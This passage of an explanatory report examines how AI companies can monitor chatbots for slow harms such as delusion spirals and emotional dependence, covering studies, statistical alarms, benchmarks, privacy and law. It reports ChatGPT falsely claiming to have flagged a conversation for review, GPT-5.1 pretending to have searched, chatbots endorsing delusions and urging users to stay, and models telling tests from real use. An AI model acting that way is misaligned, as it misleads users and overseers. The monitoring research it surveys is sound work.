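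OpenAI has a similar process in which a model audits conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that this process could have shown before release that GPT-5.1 was using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. Users would have had little reason to complain, since the arithmetic could well have been right.

This is the only new fault of its kind that the researchers know of in the period they studied, so it gives little basis for estimating how many others such an audit would miss. Researchers also can't tell how common a pattern is from a summary of a group. They still need to define the pattern, build a classifier for it and check the classifier against human labels.

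### A message, a conversation and a history

A company can detect that a chatbot gave someone dangerous instructions by reading a single reply. It has to read the whole conversation to detect a false belief that grows over an afternoon, and it may need months of conversations to detect a gradual withdrawal from friends. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing one transcript at a time, so their method would have missed a pattern spread thinly across many.

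In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied how false beliefs build up. They collected 390,447 messages from 19 people, mostly through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages as endorsing a delusion.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades with every turn:

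| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 |

The strengths of the influences are in log-odds, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect nearly vanishes after a few turns. The chatbot's influence on its own later replies starts out much weaker but lasts longer, so it can accumulate. If the chatbot endorses the delusion in every reply, this influence grows to about four times what a single reply would produce. Averaged over all the conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences and roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

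A version of the statistical model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fitted the data significantly worse. This is evidence that chatbots don't merely echo delusions, but it doesn't prove that they cause delusions. Someone entering a manic episode might write increasingly delusional messages whatever the chatbot replied, and the replies could help predict the next message only because they reflect the user's state. The labels could also exaggerate how long the influence lasts. The language model was given the three previous messages when it labelled each one, so a delusional message may have affected the labels of those that followed. The data also came from only 19 people, all of whom felt harmed, so it can't show how often such spirals happen.

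Akpinar and colleagues found similar runs of risky behaviour in conversations that appear to come from the same group of people, so the two findings aren't independent. After the chatbot asked the user to stay for its own sake, its next reply was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same. A company could look for runs of flagged replies and give them more weight than the same number scattered across many conversations.

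*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses one such spiral. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT convinced a user named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. The transcript is more than a million words long. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, reports that the company's own safety classifiers repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcript. Tools that OpenAI had built could therefore detect the warning signs, although this doesn't show that anyone there saw them at the time.

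When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation. ChatGPT replied that it had flagged it for human review, which it cannot do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the problem, which by then spanned a month of conversation. One of the team's replies encouraged him to give a thumbs down to responses that were "incorrect or otherwise problematic".

A company can detect a spiral more reliably from a user's history than from a single conversation. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier flags 1% of replies to ordinary users and 5% of replies to someone in a spiral. In a conversation with 20 replies, the chance of at least one flag is 18% for the ordinary user and 64% for the person in a spiral. Because ordinary users are far more numerous, nearly all the flagged conversations would be theirs. Over 1,000 replies, however, the ordinary user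 would get about 10 flags and the person in a spiral about 50, a difference that chance is very unlikely to produce.

In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about signs of risk and that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In tests across several conversations, they improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and 52% in cases of harm to others. But OpenAI keeps the notes for only a limited time and uses them only for acute dangers, so they aren't designed to detect that someone has gradually replaced friends with ChatGPT over a year.

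### An alarm for slow drift

A problem can grow too slowly to notice from one week to the next. Suppose a company classifies 20,000 random conversations a week without error, and the share that show the problem starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.01 percentage points a week. Chance alone moves the weekly figure by about 0.05 points (one standard deviation) and the difference between two weeks by about 0.07. A rise would have to reach about 0.14 points in a single week to be statistically significant, which is 14 times the actual rise. If the company only compared each week with the last, almost all the significant changes it found would be false alarms.

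A cumulative-sum chart adds up small excesses over a fixed starting rate. Each week, the company calculates

z = (this week's rate − 0.5%) ÷ 0.05%

new total = old total + z − 0.5, or zero if that is negative

The 0.5 subtracted each week is an allowance that stops ordinary fluctuations from piling up. The company investigates when the total passes 5. If every week's figure came out exactly at its expected value, the chart would look like this:

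| Week | Rate | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.54% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.56% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.58% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 0.59% | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.60% | 2.0 | 6.4 |

The alarm comes in week 10, though chance could move it a few weeks either way. A simpler rule, which triggers the alarm the first time a single week is three standard deviations above the starting rate, would typically do so in about week 11, so most of the benefit comes from comparing each week with a fixed rate.

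The chart works only if the starting rate stays fixed. If the company released a new version every four weeks and restarted the chart from the latest rate, the expected total would never exceed 0.4. After a year the problem would be twice as common as at the start, and the chart would probably not have raised an alarm.

The starting rate also has to be accurate. An estimate from one week's sample could easily be 0.05 points too low, and the chart would then typically give a false alarm after about ten weeks. Estimating the rate from several months of data would be safer.

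Real monitoring would be slower or less reliable than this example. With the imperfect classifier described earlier (80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate), the alarm would be expected around week 15. Real rates also vary for reasons other than sampling. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one version than between that version and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. If the company assumed a weekly variation of 0.05 points and the actual figure were 0.10, it would get a false alarm about twice a year. Allowing for the extra variation would also delay the real alarm until about week 15.

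When the only variation is chance, one chart gives a false alarm about once in 18 years. A company that tracked 20 problems in 10 user groups would have 200 charts and, if the charts were independent, would get a false alarm roughly every five weeks. That is probably manageable if someone's job is to investigate the alarms.

The company also has to keep its definition of the problem the same over time. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. One solution is to keep an archive of old conversations and run each new classifier on both the archive and current traffic. If the new classifier finds more problems in the archive than the old one did, at least part of the apparent rise comes from the change of classifier.

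### Running the same test on every version

With a fixed set of test conversations, as with a fixed starting rate, any difference between versions comes from the models, apart from chance and grading errors. The company also doesn't need to read anyone's current conversations.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built from 969 opening messages. Some were sent to ChatGPT by real users, and a model adapted the others from real messages. The test checks replies for behaviour such as flattery, claims to have a personal life and attempts to prolong the conversation. Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of checks, the lowest rate among 26 models, while Grok-3, which came out 19 months earlier, failed 67.3%. The rate for Claude Opus models changed much less, from 30.8% to 28.6% between February and September 2026, and models from DeepSeek and Qwen stayed at around 60%.

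The researchers chose messages that had provoked violations in older models, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. Some of the rules are also debatable, such as one against using "we" in a way that implies the chatbot is human. Grok-4.7 came out after the questions were public, so its developers could have trained on them. But it also did well on a separate set of longer conversations that the researchers had kept private, so the improvement probably isn't just memorisation. Huang and colleagues did not test the effects of long-term use.

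*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, covers a much wider range of behaviour, with 809 measures of what might help or harm users. In 48,540 simulated conversations, ten models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting learning, where they avoided undesirable behaviour just 16.3% of the time. However, each model had only six conversations per measure, far too few to detect a small drift in any one behaviour.

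Short tests can also miss faults that appear late in a conversation. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a simulated user repeatedly press three open models for dangerous medical advice or information about weapons. Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, but only 15% to 44% of 51st replies were. The simulated user's messages generally became less harmful during the conversations, which suggests that the models were influenced by their earlier unsafe replies. The experiment used only two requests and a single automated judge, and few real users are so persistent. But OpenAI has also said it needs to improve its safeguards in long conversations.

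Results on hard tests don't translate directly into results for users. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement allows a comparison, because it reported how an update to GPT-5 had changed undesired replies on difficult test conversations and in live traffic:

| Subject | Undesired replies on tests, before → after | Reduction on tests | Estimated reduction in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
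| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly showed an improvement in all three areas, but overstated it in two. OpenAI produced all these figures itself. In a post quoted by Santa Clara University, Adler warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish results that make them look good.

Models can often tell a test from a real conversation, which gives a company another reason to monitor live traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked which came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The tests covered coding, mathematics and scheming, and many had an obvious exam format, so a test made from users' real messages would probably be harder to spot. A model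 that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but if it does behave better, the company can discover the difference only by checking how it behaves with real users.

The same researchers tried a compromise between a fixed test and live monitoring. They took recent conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. For kinds of misbehaviour whose live rate later changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 84% of cases. GPT-5.2 took these conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

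However, the method failed to predict GPT-5.4's increase in replies that broke the rules on emotional reliance. It forecast 10.6 such replies per 100,000, a third of the actual rate. Much of the error in the worst forecasts came from differences between the simulation and the live product, which OpenAI can reduce. The method also replaces only one reply, so it can't show how a user and a new model would influence each other over the following weeks.

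### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes that they have not mentioned to anyone else. If they learn that the company analyses their conversations for signs of mental illness, some may stop asking for help, including those who most need it. An employee could misuse the results, or a court could demand them.

Having a model read the conversations reduces the privacy risk but does not eliminate it. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this with 3,000 invented conversations, many containing made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other identifying text. When the software summarised each group of conversations by quoting examples, it leaked at least one of these details in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Publishing summaries only for groups of at least 25 conversations and deleting anything that looked like an identifier reduced the measured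 leaks to zero.

That result somewhat overstates how well the defence works, because the deletion rules included patterns designed to match the planted details. The rules would miss a description such as "the only dentist in the village". A group of 25 conversations could also come entirely from one person. The minimum size removed 22 of the 54 groups, which is a serious loss for a company looking for rare harms. If a dozen users had developed the same delusion, a rule like this could hide them.

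Akpinar and colleagues suggest classifying only the chatbot's replies, encrypting the results and deleting them when they are no longer needed. This is a sensible default, although a reply such as "I'm sorry your husband hit you" reveals as much as the message it answers. The researchers also warn against using the flags to judge individual users. That restriction is easy to accept for prevalence estimates, which need only totals, but it would prevent a company from noticing someone in Allan Brooks's position.

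To detect slow harm, a company has to link one person's conversations over months, which is the most intrusive kind of monitoring. It could store a running count of flags for each account instead of the text, but a count of apparent delusions is still sensitive medical information. Less intrusively, it could ask a random sample of users for permission to study their histories. The users who agreed might not be representative, and few would have rare problems, but the company could learn whether dependence was growing among ordinary users without keeping such a record on everyone.

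## Who else can see the harm, and who acts on a warning?

Users also talk about their chatbots in public, where outsiders can study their posts without access to private conversations. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts made to a Reddit forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Those about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025, the month of the sycophantic update.

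Both trends turned upwards around May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. But the researchers allowed their trend lines to change slope only on the dates of twelve major releases, so a rise that began a few weeks earlier could have appeared to start with GPT-4o. They don't claim the model caused the change, and they note that ChatGPT's memory feature was released in April.

### How PuLSE raises an alert

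Dai and colleagues also asked how soon an outsider could have noticed. Their monitoring method, PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), finds topics in posts without a preset list. Software first converts each post into numbers that represent its meaning. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct those numbers using only a few of 64 features per post. Because of this limit, each feature tends to match a recognisable topic, such as login problems. A language model then names each feature based on example posts.

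One of PuLSE's two alarms goes off when the features no longer describe new posts well. The program then learns a new set of features from all the posts so far. This happened three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025.

The other alarm tracks topics that a person has chosen, by placing imaginary bets that a topic has grown. The program starts with a total of 1 and updates it daily:

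new total = old total × (1 + λ × (today's share − limit))

Today's share is the proportion of posts in which the topic appears, and the limit is 5% above the share's past average. The program sets the stake, λ, between 0 and 1 before it processes the day's posts. The alarm goes off when the total passes 10.

Suppose a topic used to appear in 10% of posts, which sets the limit at 10.5%, and now appears in 15%. At full stake, the total grows by 4.5% a day and passes 10 after 53 days.

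If the topic hasn't grown past its limit, the bets lose money or break even on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, however long the monitoring lasts. An ordinary significance test doesn't keep its error rate fixed if someone checks it every day. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at one in ten while tracking several topics, the program requires a higher total for each topic, which is 30 with three topics and 640 with all 64.

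One of the topics from April 2024 was "emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant". Tracking only that topic would have set off the alarm on 20 October 2024. Tracking three topics would have set it off on 29 October, six months before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update.

### The benefit of hindsight

The researchers ran this test afterwards and picked the therapy topics by hand, already knowing what had happened. With the features from March 2023, none of their tests raised an alarm. With those from September 2023, the alarm for "medical and psychological advice" came between November 2024 and May 2025, depending on the starting date and the number of topics. "Gratitude toward ChatGPT" raised an alarm in October 2024, but few people would have taken it as a warning.

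Someone who didn't know which topic mattered could have tracked all 64 and still had an alarm for emotional reliance by 17 December 2024. That alarm might have been harder to pick out, because a dozen other topics also grew significantly over the three years, and many of them could have set off alarms too. They included slow replies, hallucinations and missing conversations.

Those would not count as false alarms under PuLSE's guarantee, which covers only whether a topic has become more common on the forum. A news story or a viral joke can make a topic more common, and growth in a topic doesn't establish harm. About a fifth of the posts about therapy were personal stories of how ChatGPT had helped, compared with 1.8% of all posts. An alarm in October 2024 would have been a good reason to read the posts and commission a study, but not to withdraw GPT-4o.

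OpenAI already had some reason for concern. Its GPT-4o safety report had discussed emotional reliance that August, and its study with MIT took place that autumn. PuLSE would have added evidence that emotional use was growing.

Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and they write about whatever seems worth posting. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6% of the total, probably because that use had become routine or the discussion had moved to specialist forums. The forum is therefore a poor guide to how common a use is, though it may be a better guide to how much people care about it. OpenAI's economists classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about companionship or social and emotional issues, but at least 30% of the forum's complaints about GPT-5 in the week after its release involved emotional engagement.

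The median user posted once, so a few obsessive posters did not drive these trends. A more serious limitation is that the forum leaves out people who never post, who may include those most absorbed in a delusion.

### Emails, transcripts and outside tests

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who felt that ChatGPT knew them better than any human did and was revealing cosmic secrets to them. The senders sounded delighted and would probably have given their conversations excellent ratings, but Altman was worried enough by the messages to ask colleagues to investigate.

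Emails contain details that ratings lack, but they don't show how common a problem is. The same reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Those cases justify an urgent investigation. But ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so the count can't show whether crises were more frequent than they would otherwise have been.

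Users also need a working way to report problems. ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had reported his conversation to OpenAI. The claim was persuasive enough to make Adler doubt what he knew from four years at the company. He told Fortune (2025) that he had asked OpenAI whether the chatbot had gained this ability, which it had not.

Donated transcripts let researchers follow a belief from its first appearance, as in the earlier study of 19 people's delusions, but the donors in that study were not typical users. Dai and colleagues cite a 2026 study of donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which also found that emotional engagement grew over time.

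Outside testers can look for faults that users haven't noticed. In October 2025 the child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. A year later Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

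That month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on another failure, in the system that should warn parents when a child is at risk. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a commentary by Brinsa, describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts got no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. The test shows that the alerts can fail, but with only four accounts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. OpenAI could narrow that range by repeating the test with thousands of accounts. Even a low rate could affect many families, since nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a US government overview.

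### Why warnings go unheeded

When the emails arrived in March 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

Somebody also has to deal with the results of a search. The investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center describes a tiny group at OpenAI with millions of ChatGPT messages to search. It opens with Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. According to its headline, the group reads the darkest chats "too late to help".

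OpenAI's estimates imply that about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If reading each case took five minutes, the company would need 2,500 full-time reviewers. If a classifier selected only the most urgent 1% for review, 25 reviewers would be enough, but no human would see the cases it wrongly ranked lower.

OpenAI pays people to read conversations on a larger scale when the purpose is to improve its models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people were reading users' prompts, including sensitive and personal ones, for this purpose. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes them as outside contractors who see anonymised conversations. They couldn't simply take over the safety team's work, because they can't help users they can't identify,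 and judging a crisis takes training. Still, the larger scale of this reading suggests that the safety team's size reflects the company's priorities as well as the difficulty of the job.

Reviewers also need a useful way to respond when they find a problem. OpenAI has said that a small team reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others and can ban those users. A ban might protect a victim, but it would do little for a user who is gradually withdrawing from friends.

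Staff can also disagree about whether a warning is good enough to act on. After the study with MIT linked heavy use to worse outcomes, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI dropped the idea and returned to it only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The critics were right that the study could not prove that heavy use caused harm, but such proof wasn't needed to justify a reminder that takes little work to add and that users can easily ignore.

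Growth targets make such suggestions harder to accept. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

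OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

She has a point, since people seldom return to a useless tool. The Times account also doesn't show that OpenAI weakened a safeguard to reach the 5% goal. But people also return to things they find hard to put down, so return visits can't show that engagement is healthy. If a break reminder reduced daily users by 0.5%, it would offset a tenth of the growth goal, while its benefit to users might not count towards any goal.

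### What the law requires

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure their chatbots' harm to users and how they make money from engagement. The orders did not require the companies to start measuring harm or to publish the results. A year later the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to the public, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The FTC confirmed the investigation but declined further comment, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*, so it is unclear whether the investigation covers engagement metrics.

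California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As signed, it requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors to take a break every three hours. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number rises when more users are in distress, but also when a company gets better at detecting distress. A company that missed half its cases could therefore look safer than one that found them all. The law does not require anyone to measure dependence or loneliness. It lets people sue without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

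European law comes closer to a general duty to monitor. Under the AI Act, makers of the most powerful models must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. A user slowly losing touch with friends would probably not count as a serious incident. The Digital Services Act is broader, requiring the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to users' mental well-being every year and give approved researchers access to data. These duties apply to a chatbot only if regulators designate it as one of those services.

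US states had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that a patchwork of state laws could complicate compliance without protecting children much. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But slow harm may never be documented unless someone has a duty to measure it.

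### What lawsuits have revealed

Courts and prosecutors can demand internal records that researchers never see. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that several states investigating users' safety subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, and that the company promised to respond "constructively". Florida had sued OpenAI earlier that month after two shootings whose alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged them to seek real-world support.

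The family of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in April 2025, has made the most specific claim about internal monitoring. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company did not step in. If this is true, OpenAI had a warning but no effective process for acting on it. The company denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. After the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

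Mills counts five settled wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. Settlements usually end a case before a court decides what happened, so a family may receive compensation while the evidence stays private. The account of OpenAI's 5% growth goal came from employees who spoke to reporters, not from a court's findings.

### Making a warning count

Companies should decide what result would stop a launch before they see how popular the new version is. They also have to decide whether to require evidence of harm before blocking a version or evidence of safety before releasing it. Suppose a chatbot breaks its rules on emotional reliance in 30 of every 100,000 replies, and the company will not accept an increase of 6 or more per 100,000. It could block a new version only if a test shows a significant increase, or release it only if the test rules out an increase that large with 95% confidence.

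| Rule | Replies tested per version | Chance of holding back a version that adds none | Chance of releasing a version that adds 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if there is a significant increase | 700,000 | 2.5% | About 50% |
| Release only if an increase of 6 is ruled out | 700,000 | 34% | 5% |
| Release only if an increase of 6 is ruled out | 2.8 million | Under 1% | 5% |

The stricter rule catches far more bad versions, but the company has to collect four times as much data or delay many good ones. OpenAI's reasoning appears to have been closer to the first rule in August 2026, when it released GPT-5.6 Sol on the grounds that undesirable responses had not increased in live experiments. In setting the limit, a company also has to judge how much harm is acceptable. If a service sends 100 million replies a day, an extra 6 bad replies per 100,000 means 6,000 more each day.

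A company can't set a numerical threshold for a problem that nobody has defined, but it can decide in advance how to respond to a PuLSE alarm or a cluster of strange emails. For example, it might give a named person two weeks to read a sample of conversations and write down what the company will do. Many of these investigations would take staff time and find nothing, but the company has to run them to catch the few problems that matter.

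Someone also needs the authority to stop a release, and that person should not have a growth target. OpenAI overruled its own testers in April 2025 and later promised that behavioural problems could block a launch despite good A/B results. However, a safety officer who is blamed for bad launches but not for delayed improvements will tend to block too much. Delay can also do harm, as holding back GPT-5 would have kept people on GPT-4o, which was worse at recognising a user in trouble. The officer should therefore compare a new version with the one users would otherwise keep, and publish the number of objections and how often managers overruled them.

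Outside access to data would make it harder for a company to ignore its own warnings. But every additional copy of people's conversations creates a privacy risk, and the records can still exist after the company's promises about them no longer hold. Brinsa reports that Character.AI has filed for bankruptcy and that a would-be buyer is offering $10 million for assets including the app and people's past conversations. The deal depends on transferring those records without asking users for consent again.

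Dai and colleagues suggest public platforms for collecting users' experiences. These would need no company records but, like any complaints box, would collect reports only from people who chose to submit them. Alternatively, approved researchers could send their analysis code to the company and receive only totals, not transcripts. An auditor would need to confirm that the company had run the code on complete data.
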